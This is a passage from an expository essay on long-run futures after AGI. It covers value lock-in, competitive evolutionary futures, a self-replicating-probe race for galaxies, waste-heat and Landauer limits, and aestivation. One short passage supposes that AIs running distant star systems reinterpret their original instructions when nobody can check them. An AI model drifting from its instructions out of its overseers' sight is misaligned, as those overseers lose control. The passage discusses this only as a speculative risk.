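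Finnveden and colleagues try to provide that support in *AGI and Lock-In*. They conclude that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. The paper's main case assumes an institution with no military or economic equal. Such an institution could store copies of everything it needs around the Earth, so only a global disaster could destroy it. Natural disasters on that scale mainly threaten civilisation by raising dust that blocks the Sun for a few years, and AIs could prepare other sources of power. The AIs could also move into space before the Sun's expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years.

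Other agents might be more dangerous than asteroids. But the institution could build loyal AIs that far outnumbered everyone else, and use them to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength, or leaving to settle space independently. The remaining threats would be alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable energy, and any physical event that affected the whole universe. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible but take no position on how likely it is.

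Even saying that this is feasible is a strong claim over such long periods. To have a 99 percent chance of lasting a billion years, an institution must have an average risk of collapse of no more than about one in 100 billion a year. No human institution provides evidence about risks that small.

MacAskill argues that a regime wouldn't need to be so secure at the start. A government that is safe for ten years can use that time to make itself safe for the next twenty, then for forty after that, which the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the risk of losing power is 10 percent in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. Twenty-seven periods cover more than a billion years. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the regime has only a 6 percent chance of surviving all of them, but if the risk halves each period, it has an 81 percent chance.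 The argument therefore depends on whether the risk per period keeps falling.

MacAskill gives several reasons why successors' values might become fixed. Digital rulers could live indefinitely and copy themselves. If Stalin could have done this, copies of him could have held every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers could also design their subjects to approve of them, so they wouldn't need to watch for rebels. Individuals might make their own convictions unshakeable, out of zeal or because their community expected it. And once a civilisation had invented nearly everything it ever would, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power.

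A society can keep changing after lock-in. Like Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill treats lock-in as a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how things will turn out, much as a roulette ball is unpredictable until it settles into a slot. He estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

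### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what happens if nobody gains this kind of control. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

The rise of farming is the main historical example. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. Stone Age people had no way to decide together.

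Digital minds could go through a similar change much faster by copying and modifying themselves to suit their work. Assadi sees three ways to avoid this. A world government could ban practices that help some competitors but that most people don't want. Separate powers could agree to ban them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of some remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans, had this sort of protection from farmers before ships could cross the ocean reliably.

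Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could steer evolution is therefore too strong if either of the other two routes works. Defence might be enough between stars, where distance gives an advantage to whoever is already there. It would let groups keep what they have, but wouldn't help them win unclaimed territory. As MacAskill notes, the first allocation of star systems could then become permanent, however unfair.

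Assadi combines the three routes into a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three fail, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these at 70, 60 and 50 percent would have to accept at least a 21 percent chance of an evolutionary future. To get that minimum below 1 percent, they would need to think each route almost 80 percent likely to work if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, and says the total should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first. The argument is meant to show that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident about at least one of the routes.

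Competition may not always win without these protections. Many practices that put groups at a competitive disadvantage survive today, and religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive. Assadi replies that technology now changes too quickly for selection to find the best institutions for any one level of technology. If invention slowed down, selection would have time to find them. MacAskill expects the end of invention to make societies more stable. Both could be right, because a singleton would face fewer surprises, while rivals in an open contest would have more time to wear one another down.

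### What stands in the way of agreement

No state has ever ruled the world. International bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can offer or withhold help, but they can't force a state to obey. A world government might grow out of such bodies, or one country might conquer the rest after a period of very rapid economic growth. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar proportional rise from 15 percent might give one country nearly all of it. If several countries grew this quickly at the same time, none would gain that advantage.

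A world government might also decay. As Assadi notes, Hanson, whose *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* disputed MacAskill's earlier account of lock-in, has pointed out that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to rot with age. Competitors normally replace the ones that rot, but a world government would have none. Faithful copies of its original AIs would slow the decay only if changes in the AIs were causing it. The cause might instead be rules that piled up until nobody could manage them.

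Groups sometimes manage shared resources without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the scheme themselves and could see one another's boats, but states and AIs may have to bargain over things they can't observe.

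Two rational states would usually do better to divide what they want than to fight over it. They may fail to agree because neither can reveal its strength without weakening itself. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without helping an enemy block the retaliation. They also need a way to make promises binding. Suppose both states know that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed land accordingly. The favoured state then controls more resources, which makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding the rest.

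AIs might overcome this obstacle by showing each other their code, or by building machines together to enforce their treaties. MacAskill imagines two countries agreeing that all their military and police AIs will obey a treaty, with each able to inspect the other's. But sharing code doesn't guarantee honesty. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for checking whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The winning program secretly let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Code for a system like today's neural networks might be even harder to read. Assadi thinks it premature to assume that future technology will favour openness over deception.

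Binding commitments can also do harm. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that advanced AI could let countries make irrevocable threats as well as promises, such as a threat to retaliate even when retaliation would hurt them too. If two powers each made such threats before talking to each other, they might be unable to back down.

Agreement would be easier if successors wanted the same things, or if they were so rich that more wealth hardly mattered. People generally value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so prosperity makes a risky fight less attractive to them, but a fitness-maximiser may always want more. Moral views might also converge as knowledge improved, but only if there are moral facts to discover or different minds reach similar conclusions after careful thought. AIs with unrelated goals might not discover such facts or reach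 the same conclusions.

### Permanent mistakes

Making values permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. A government that had locked in the common opinions of 1700 could have preserved slavery indefinitely. Some later moral progress may have depended on younger people growing up with different views, and a society that designed its young to agree with their elders would lose that source of progress. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show that lock-in might happen without anyone planning it. They modelled populations whose norms change while people use AI frequently, and found a risk of lock-in when AI systems aligned with people's values don't adapt as those values change.

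A deliberate lock-in could be worse, since the first group able to carry one out might be cruel. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator could ignore opposing arguments. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to be compared with. It could stagnate without falling behind a rival, and stagnation might even help it last.

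In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Dai argued that if the only reliable way to protect values sacrificed 99 percent of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible. Finnveden agreed that any reasonable civilisation would want to keep thinking about its values.

A successor could try to fix only the procedure for changing its values, protecting open debate but no particular conclusion. It would then have to decide in advance what counts as a good reason to change. If the rules were too strict, it would keep its early errors, and if they were too loose, a persuasive but mistaken argument like the one Dai describes could lead it to abandon good values.

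## The race to settle space and how much it would burn

Successors could enforce laws and treaties most easily while they all lived around one star. Nobody owns the billions of galaxies beyond it, and whoever reaches a star first may be able to keep it for good. A race for these galaxies could decide which successors end up with most of the reachable universe, but it could also use up some of the resources they were competing for.

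### Self-replicating probes

A race would not require large fleets, because a self-replicating probe only has to reach one star, build copies of itself from local material and send them onward. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson calls such a probe a seed and imagines sizes from a pollen grain to a battleship. On arrival, the seed starts a small industry, with mines, factories and power generators, and later builds launchers for the next generation of probes. It has no human crew, but minds could travel on board as data or arrive later as signals.

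If every colony founded two others, the 37th generation alone would contain more colonies than the Milky Way has stars. In earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg outlined how a civilisation could reach every accessible galaxy this way using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. Proposed payloads range from 500 tons to less than a millionth of a gram.

### Hanson's frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) formally models how settlers would behave if such an expansion went on for long enough. In the model, resources lie at scattered sites, such as stars, with nearly empty space between them. Each site can supply only so much in a short time, so settlers who want to grow quickly must occupy many. They use sites destructively, because nobody can soon reuse the resources that go into probes and launchers. The model also assumes that nothing travels faster than light,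 that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a site before reaching it. Finally, it assumes that settlers differ in how they behave and that colonies tend to resemble the ones that founded them.

In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = N(s) / A(x)

N(s) is the number of probes a colony can launch after growing for s years, and A(x) is the number that must set out for one to survive a journey of x light years. If probes fly at speed v, a generation takes s + x/v years, so the frontier advances at x / (s + x/v).

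If a lineage at the frontier had G above 1, its colonies could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still found at least one new colony each. Lineages that did so would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until G fell to 1. At that point, however many probes a frontier colony launches, on average just one survives to found another colony, much as a wild plant scatters thousands of seeds and leaves one successor.

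As an invented example, suppose probes fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying are lost every 10 light years. Suppose also that colonies grow quickly for 200 years, then more slowly as they exhaust the best material.

| Years before launch | Probes launched | Distance at which one survives (light years) | Speed of the frontier (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 20 | 14% |
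| 200 | 256 | 80 | 22% |
| 300 | 1,024 | 100 | 20% |
| 400 | 2,048 | 110 | 18% |

The colonies that launch probes after 200 years determine how fast the frontier moves. A colony that waited 300 years and sent all its probes 80 light years would found four colonies instead of one, but its more numerous descendants would advance at only 17 percent of light speed and fall behind the frontier.

If a colony spent half its resources on comfort, art or anything else that doesn't launch probes, it would send 128 probes instead of 256 and have to aim for 70 light years instead of 80. If its descendants did the same, they would be about 7,400 light years behind by the time the frontier had crossed the Milky Way. Preserving a site doesn't help in the race either, since the frontier gains nothing from what remains after the probes leave. Hanson therefore expects frontier settlers to be "rapacious and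 hardscrapple", spending almost nothing on luxuries, growing as fast as they can and ignoring the long-term consequences for the sites they use. He thinks their lives would be about as hard as those of most wild animals, or of most people in history, but that they could still find value and happiness in them.

The same example suggests that selection against small luxuries is weak. A lineage that spent 1 percent of its resources on them would be only about 100 light years behind after crossing the galaxy, little more than one hop. Distance depends on the logarithm of the number of probes, so a few more or fewer make little difference, and toughness matters far more. In Hanson's model, when the risk per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary probes do no better than a million that can penetrate twice as far. A frontier colony in the example would devote up to 16 times as many resources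 to each probe for that improvement.

### When the centre loses control

A government could in principle prevent all this. While the home system is still growing and inventing, it can send richer and better-equipped ships after anyone who leaves without permission. Hanson argues that this threat fades once growth and invention slow down. Pursuers then have the same ships as the settlers and must make the same stops, so they can't catch up with a frontier that is already moving as fast as possible. Weapons fired from far away are also easier to dodge. Once enough settlers with varied aims are far enough away, neither threats nor rewards from the centre can change what happens at the frontier.

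But a central government doesn't have to reach the frontier if it controls what leaves. Hanson allows that a strong government might keep every colonist's character nearly the same for a million years, with each one policing its neighbours and descendants. If they all wanted to expand slowly, they would. Such stability would be remarkable in people, but less so in AIs that protect their goals with the error-correcting storage described earlier, provided the government has settled on those goals before the first unsupervised launch.

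Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. Those minimums imply an expected share of only 0.25 percent, though the true share could be much higher. He doesn't claim that his scenario is likely, and he says he is neither praising it nor warning against it.

### What the frontier leaves behind

Most of the settled universe would eventually be far behind the frontier, so its value would depend mainly on what happens in those regions. If every colony spent everything on the race, the frontier would leave behind wrecked probes and deserted settlements. Hanson compares the result to a forest after a wildfire that burned the kindling but hardly touched the tree trunks, because settlers would have consumed only what supports rapid growth. In his 1998 paper, he therefore predicts "large quiet regions with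 vast unused resources".

A few settlers who stayed behind would change this completely. Even from only a few developed sites, they could send probes to the deserted ones nearby. If, as Hanson assumes, taking a developed site by force would take more resources than the site is worth, they could hold the region indefinitely. He thinks competition selects against leaving such settlers, "though only weakly", as the 1 percent example would suggest. The character of a whole region might then depend for a very long time on an incidental feature of how passing settlers decided whom to leave. If the settlers who stay are eudaemonic, the region they hold could be good even if the frontier is harsh.

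### The price of speed

Hanson's settlers move in hops that are short compared with a galaxy, so selection can act over many generations. Sandberg instead studies very long journeys, which need few generations, and asks how many resources it takes to travel faster.

Suppose a civilisation can convert matter entirely into energy, which nobody knows how to do but physics doesn't rule out. The civilisation sets aside a mass R for the launch, makes a fraction f of it into probes of mass m each, and converts the rest. A probe moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The factor γ is 1 at rest and rises without limit as v approaches c.

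There are fR/m probes, so together they need energy of (γ − 1)fRc². The energy available is (1 − f)Rc². Setting these equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

| Share of the mass made into probes (f) | γ | Speed (share of light speed) | Time behind a light beam after a billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.436 | 1.3 billion years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.866 | 155 million years |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.963 | 38 million years |
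| 0.1 | 10 | 0.995 | 5 million years |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99995 | 50,000 years |

The last column ignores the expansion of space. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves a tenth as many probes and makes each one only half a percent faster. But over a billion light years, that extra speed gives a lead of 5 million years, so rivals in a race might well accept having fewer probes.

Probes also need fuel to slow down when they arrive, unless something outside the probe slows it, such as a magnetic sail or the expansion of space. With a perfect engine that turns all its fuel into light, a probe at γ = 2 must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload before braking, and one at γ = 10 about 20 times as much. With the exhaust speed Sandberg gives for a fusion rocket, his formula gives a ratio of about 64,000 at γ = 2.

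Sandberg then considers sending probes to every part of the reachable universe so that all of them arrive at the same time. Those with the farthest to go fly at nearly the speed of light, and the others fly at speeds proportional to the distance they have to cover. In a universe that isn't expanding, f is about 0.27 however heavy the probes are, so about 27 percent of the budget becomes probes and 73 percent becomes energy.

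That 73 percent applies only to the stock of matter settlers launch from, not to the whole universe. By Sandberg's estimate, one solar system's worth of mass could send more than 5,000 tons of probes at γ = 3.7 to every star in the reachable universe. That would use up about one star in 10²².

Even a much more extreme race would use little of the total. At a γ of about 100 million, collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang start creating new particles, and other obstacles probably arise at much lower speeds. Getting the same probes to that speed would take about 100 million times the energy needed for γ = 2. If the slower launch uses the resources of one solar system, the faster one would need 100 million solar systems, or about a thousandth of the Milky Way. After a billion light years, the probes would be less than two seconds behind a light beam, so using more energy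 would barely make them arrive sooner.

### Why the richer rival wins

Two groups from the same star might race each other. Sandberg finds that the group with more resources wins everything if each can see what the other is doing. The richer group sends equally heavy probes to the same places and uses its surplus to make them faster. If the poorer group turns half its resources into probes, they would fly at 0.866 of light speed. A group with twice the resources could match those probes using a quarter of its own, and its probes would fly at 0.968 of light speed. They would arrive 122 years earlier at a star 1,000 light years away.

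The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to the best destinations. If the richer group noticed, it could do the same and still win those places, though it would have to give up some others for a while. Secrecy and unpredictability therefore help the poorer group. Once both fleets are as fast as physics allows, extra energy no longer helps and luck decides who arrives first. Each group might then launch huge numbers of risky probes, which Sandberg likens to lottery tickets.

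Early wealth can also matter more than an early start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to go straight there, but can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. The rival has to gather for at least 7 years to get enough energy, but if it gathers for more than 40, it can no longer catch up. The richer group could have avoided defeat by claiming the nearby stars itself.

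Successors with no rivals would lose very little by thinking carefully before they expand. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so it makes sense to put off launching while technology is still improving. But if an equally fast rival doesn't stop to think, successors who delay even one year can lose every star they were both aiming for.

### Whether eudaemonic agents could keep up

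In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that eudaemonic agents would expand almost exactly as fast as fitness-maximisers. They would use strategy-stealing, racing for space as hard as anyone until they had claimed all they could, and only then start creating worthwhile lives. Buhler, in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, finds the argument thought-provoking but "far from unassailable".

Their one handicap in the race is that each probe must carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe already needs an AI, star maps and an enormous technical library, so the instructions might add a billionth to its data. Fuel, shielding and machinery far outweigh the data, so Shulman supposes that the extra load might slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the eudaemonic probe would be 0.01 light years, or less than four days, behind a fitness-maximiser's. An awkwardly placed star or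 a collision with a pebble would matter more.

In an endless universe, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the race. If the eudaemonic probes had a lead of 10 light years, a rival with that advantage would catch them after 10 trillion light years. But because space is expanding, nothing from Earth can travel even a six-hundredth of that distance. The race therefore ends, and nobody has a reason to burn resources at the last sites to gain speed. Only an agent that values burning for its own sake would have a reason to burn them.

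The instructions must still be intact and in force when the race is over. Copying errors are a small problem, as the earlier calculation about backups showed. It is harder to ensure that AIs running whole star systems don't reinterpret their instructions when nobody is close enough to check. This risk grows with the number of generations of colonies. If one colony in 10,000 lost its original purpose at its founding, 12 percent of lineages would lose it while crossing the Milky Way in 80-light-year hops, but only 0.03 percent would lose it over three long jumps.

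It is uncertain whether long jumps are possible. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. Sandberg calculates that the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance, so a journey takes few probes up to a certain length and soon takes impractically many beyond it. That length depends partly on how much coarse dust there is in space, and estimates vary widely. If there is little dust, jumps could be long enough for the race to end after a few generations, too few for selection to have much effect.

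Shulman's argument also depends on defence taking few resources, since agents that must arm themselves forever can't turn to anything else. Sandberg gives one reason to expect this. A civilisation that can convert matter into energy can threaten to destroy its own resources, leaving an invader worse off than if it had stayed at home. This threat deters invaders who want the resources but not those who want the owner gone. Hanson adds that long-distance weapons might be able to destroy a settled site even if nobody could capture it. Ships might evade such weapons by moving unpredictably, but a computer built around a star couldn't, so the defenders might have to give up the most efficient ways of using their energy.

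Impatience could be a more serious weakness. In the example above, the frontier takes 450,000 years to cross the galaxy. An agent that discounted the future by only a thousandth of a percent a year would wait that long only if waiting multiplied its eventual reward by about 90. But eudaemonic agents far behind the frontier can no longer affect the race, so they could start living well while the newest colonies kept racing. This rule would be easy to put in a probe's instructions, though the colonies at the frontier would be following orders from ancestors who never shared their circumstances.

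### Whether concern for suffering would survive

Buhler's thesis is that some values lead to more expansion than others, so agents with those values will control more of the future, other things being equal. This selection can happen inside a civilisation, as its most expansionist members gain influence, or between civilisations that spread at different rates. Buhler thinks it would be much stronger inside a civilisation, because there is more for selection to act on, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. He considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect would be, largely because of Shulman's reply.

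In a follow-up essay he argues that the reply works less well for agents who care about suffering. If two groups both want to fill the galaxy with happiness but only one minds causing pain along the way, only that group has to weigh each expansion against the harm it might do. It can't put off preventing some of that harm until the race is over. If the minds that run mines and factories can suffer, they will suffer during the expansion, and a war with a rival could do terrible damage before anyone had planned how to avoid it. Members of the careful group might join the reckless one and try to reform it, but Buhler expects it to push out any who slowed it down.

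How much this matters depends on whether caution delays a group once or at every stop. In the example with 80-light-year hops, a group that delayed its first launch by a century to study the problem would always be about 22 light years behind. If caution made each generation take 20 years longer, for instance because workers that can't suffer were less efficient, the group would be more than 5,000 light years behind after crossing the galaxy. So agents who care about suffering would do best to finish their research before leaving and to build fast workers that can't suffer, though nobody knows whether such workers are possible.

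One commenter on Buhler's essay worries that some essential technology might require suffering. If so, civilisations that refused to cause it would lose to those willing to. Another points out that good enough engines would take everyone to nearly the speed of light, so mildly and extremely expansionist civilisations would spread at about the same rate. Sandberg's figures support this for flight speed, but not for the time colonies spend growing between flights. A third thinks selection inside a civilisation would be fairly weak, noting that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more grasping than average, but not drastically so. This is only one case, and it comes from before any race in space has begun.

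### How much would burn

Hanson never estimates what fraction of all resources the race would consume, though his title suggests enormous waste. The fraction could be tiny. A Sun-like star shines for about 10 billion years, so if settlers could use only its light and left after 200 years, they would use about one part in 50 million of its lifetime output. Large losses require a way to consume a star's matter quickly, such as the conversion to energy that Sandberg assumes.

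Sandberg's arithmetic also casts doubt on Carlsmith's example of a fitness-maximiser that burns a galaxy to travel 1 percent faster. A ship already moving at 99 percent of light speed can gain only about 1 percent more, and reaching 99.99 percent takes about 11 times as much energy as reaching 99 percent, which is far less than a galaxy would supply. Sandberg concludes that even a very fast expansion would use a very small share of the energy it could reach.

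The same reassurance does not extend to the number of probes. Suppose two rivals want a galaxy that is worth V to each of them. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first wins with probability a/(a + b), so its expected gain is

V × a/(a + b) − a

If two equal rivals compete for a galaxy worth V, each does best by spending V/4 when the other does the same, so together they burn half of what the galaxy is worth. Ten equal rivals would burn 90 percent. They would all be better off if they agreed to spend a tenth as much, since their chances of winning would stay the same.

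A fitness-maximiser would refuse such an agreement. If it burned an entire galaxy's worth of resources to win the next one, so that b = V, an opponent who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose would do best to spend nothing and let it go. Early in the race, however, each win leads to more, so if the galaxy gave its owner uncontested access to three others, the prize would be worth 4V and the opponent would do better to match the fitness-maximiser's spending. Eudaemonic agents should therefore compete hardest at the beginning and give up near the end, as Shulman recommends. This assumes that extra probes keep improving the odds. If a few probes are enough to claim a galaxy and hold it, most of the waste disappears.

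A comment on Carlsmith's talk gives one numerical estimate of the damage. The commenter puts the chance that space favours the defender, so that whoever reaches a resource first can hold it using few resources, at about 80 percent. On that estimate, doing nothing to restrain fitness-maximisers would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The calculation assumes that nothing is lost if defence is easy and everything is lost if it isn't. The figure therefore means about a 20 percent chance of losing nearly everything, not that a fifth of the galaxies would burn.

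The expected loss could be higher or lower than calculated. If defence is easy, fitness-maximisers would also keep whatever they reached first. If they started with a tenth of the resources and kept that share, the expected loss would be 28 percent. The loss would be lower if a universe they won entirely still had some value, which, as noted earlier, it might. The 80 percent is a personal judgement about a kind of warfare nobody has seen.

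The commenter also mentions a danger that the 20 percent doesn't cover. An agent with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Defences that use few resources wouldn't protect against it, so somebody would have to prevent it everywhere.

Sandberg thinks it would be risky to leave settlement unregulated, even if travelling fast uses few resources. Settlers who are too far apart to coordinate could still waste a great deal by fighting, or by using resources early for fear of losing them. They would have to agree on rules before they lost contact. One rule could assign each galaxy an owner in advance, so that settlers would gain nothing by arriving first.

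## Limits to growth, and successors that stop expanding

Successors would race for galaxies only if they always wanted more. Some might stop growing because they reach physical limits, or because they already have what they want. For a successor that stays on one planet, the first limit is heat.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat. A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only when it gets hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat would remain if every power station stopped emitting carbon dioxide, so Pueyo expected it to limit even fusion.

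Their formula for the warming, slightly rearranged, is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The fourth root appears because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) reports that world energy use grew by about 2 percent a year from 1965 to 2024, reaching 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times that much power from sunlight. If growth continued at 2 percent a year, energy use would double every 35 years, and waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 440 years.

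| Warming from waste heat | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 2% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.4% | 224 | 445 |
| 6 °C | 8.6% | 316 | 628 |
| 42 °C | 72% | 423 | 842 |
| 54 °C | 100% | 440 | 875 |

Balbi and Lingam treat 6 °C as enough to risk a worldwide collapse of biodiversity and 42 °C as roughly the point where an Earth-like planet could start losing its water.

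Most remedies would delay overheating only briefly if energy use kept growing exponentially. Halving the waste heat from each unit of energy would gain 35 years. A shade that blocked all sunlight would prevent warming only until year 440, and it would kill plants. Machines that could work at 200 °C would gain 93 years beyond that, though the scientist James Lovelock expected machines to want a cool Earth too (see the next section). Solar panels add less heat than reactors because the ground would anyway have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture. But perfectly black panels covering the whole planet would still warm it by 27 °C, and in less than 460 years demand would exceed their total output.

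Energy use may not keep growing exponentially. Gurovich found that a straight line, rising by about a quarter of a trillion watts each year, fits the same six decades equally well. At that rate, waste heat would take about 500,000 years to match absorbed sunlight. Neither curve is a good guide to successors, because both describe an economy that depends on human workers. An AI economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the same point in 13 years.

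Balbi and Lingam see three main outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. It can make its planet uninhabitable with waste heat, slow down, or move its machines into space, where they can shed heat over a much larger area. Waste heat can end growth on Earth, but it also gives a successor that is able to leave a reason to expand into space. Even there, growth of 2 percent a year would require the Sun's whole output after about 1,540 years.

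### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Successors that run on computers face a second limit wherever they live. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of memory:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Erasure turns a bit that could be 0 or 1 into one that is certainly 0. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that uncertainty can't vanish, so an equal amount of disorder, or entropy, must appear somewhere else. Adding a given amount of entropy to colder surroundings takes less heat, so erasing a bit there takes less energy.

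At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum would be about a hundred times lower for a computer that could release its heat into the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at 2.7 kelvin. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It still has to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory for reuse.

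### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the lowest temperature that accelerating expansion allows. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would then be about 10³⁰ times lower than at today's background temperature.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible should gather resources early, switch nearly everything off and wait. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and proposed it to explain why nobody has seen aliens. With the full gain from waiting, converting the Earth's mass to energy would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

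They accept that the practical gain would be smaller. At the lowest temperatures, a civilisation the size of a cluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. They consider a hundred-millionth of a kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects limit the computer more than heat does. The universe will be that cold in around 270 billion years, and the gain would then be a factor of about 270 million.

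A civilisation that planned to aestivate would still settle galaxies, because it has to claim its resources before it sleeps. It would also leave machines awake to guard those resources, and the machines might forbid anyone else to launch self-replicating probes. Such a successor would use almost no resources for billions of years, but it would control as many as a fitness-maximiser that had expanded equally far.

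*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) rejects the hypothesis's reason for waiting, which is that computing will be more efficient once the universe has cooled. The hypothesis assumes that a computer must send its entropy into the background radiation. But the universe contains things at different temperatures, such as stars and cold gas, and a computer can use up those differences instead.

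If a block of metal at 400 kelvin touches one at 100 kelvin, and each warms by 1 kelvin for every joule it absorbs, both end up at 250 kelvin and their total entropy rises by a fixed amount. If an ideal engine ran between them instead, the blocks could absorb the entropy from erasing about 5 × 10²² bits by the time both reached 250 kelvin. This number depends only on the blocks, so it would be no larger in a trillion years.

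Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. The background would then be the only colder thing left, and the original argument would apply. Until then, the civilisation has an incentive to expand. Even cold, inert matter is useful, because a container made from it can hold radiation and provide another place to put entropy.

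Both sides use simplified physics, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a finite region might hold too little background radiation for either argument to work. But they have removed the main reason for a successor to wait early on, when it would be deciding whether to leave most of its stars alone.

### Ćirković's case against empires

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) had earlier given a different reason to expect quiet civilisations, which is that they wouldn't want to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads across its galaxy, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home system and tries to use what it has more efficiently. People want land and children because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted them. Uploads and robots would have no infants to protect, no genes to pass on and no habitat to fill before a rival species did. Ćirković thinks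 it is inconsistent to explain human conquest by evolution and then expect beings without that biology to keep conquering.

Distance also makes a large society less efficient. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would experience that as more than four million years. If a society's members need to think together, they have good reason to stay close.

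Such a society needn't leave when its star dies, either. Stars convert less than 1 percent of their mass into energy, and Ćirković notes that a dead star's gravity can supply at least ten times as much. Even with fusion alone, a successor that could fuse all of Jupiter's hydrogen and used energy at today's human rate would have enough for about 10²¹ years, but if its use grew by 2 percent a year, the hydrogen would run out in about 2,260 years.

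Ćirković adds that wars of conquest are wasteful, that settlers would destroy alien ecosystems, and that a state with large colonial forces could turn them on its own citizens. He also argues that human history has had far more city-states than empires, though he considers this his weakest argument. Astronomers have found no civilisation that uses the light of a whole galaxy, which fits his view that city-states are the rule but would also be true if the universe were empty.

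The argument about motives is limited, because a successor with no urge to conquer could still want matter as a means to something else, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds. Even Ćirković's city-states would send tiny probes around the galaxy to gather information and watch for danger. Whether the city-states expanded further would depend on whether more matter would serve their goals.

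### Goals that can be satisfied

A goal is satiable if limited resources can fulfil, or nearly fulfil, it. Keeping a readable copy of every book people have written is satiable, since one planet has ample room for the copies. Computing as many digits of pi as possible is insatiable, because every extra star allows more digits.

Suppose a successor with a satiable goal values R stars at

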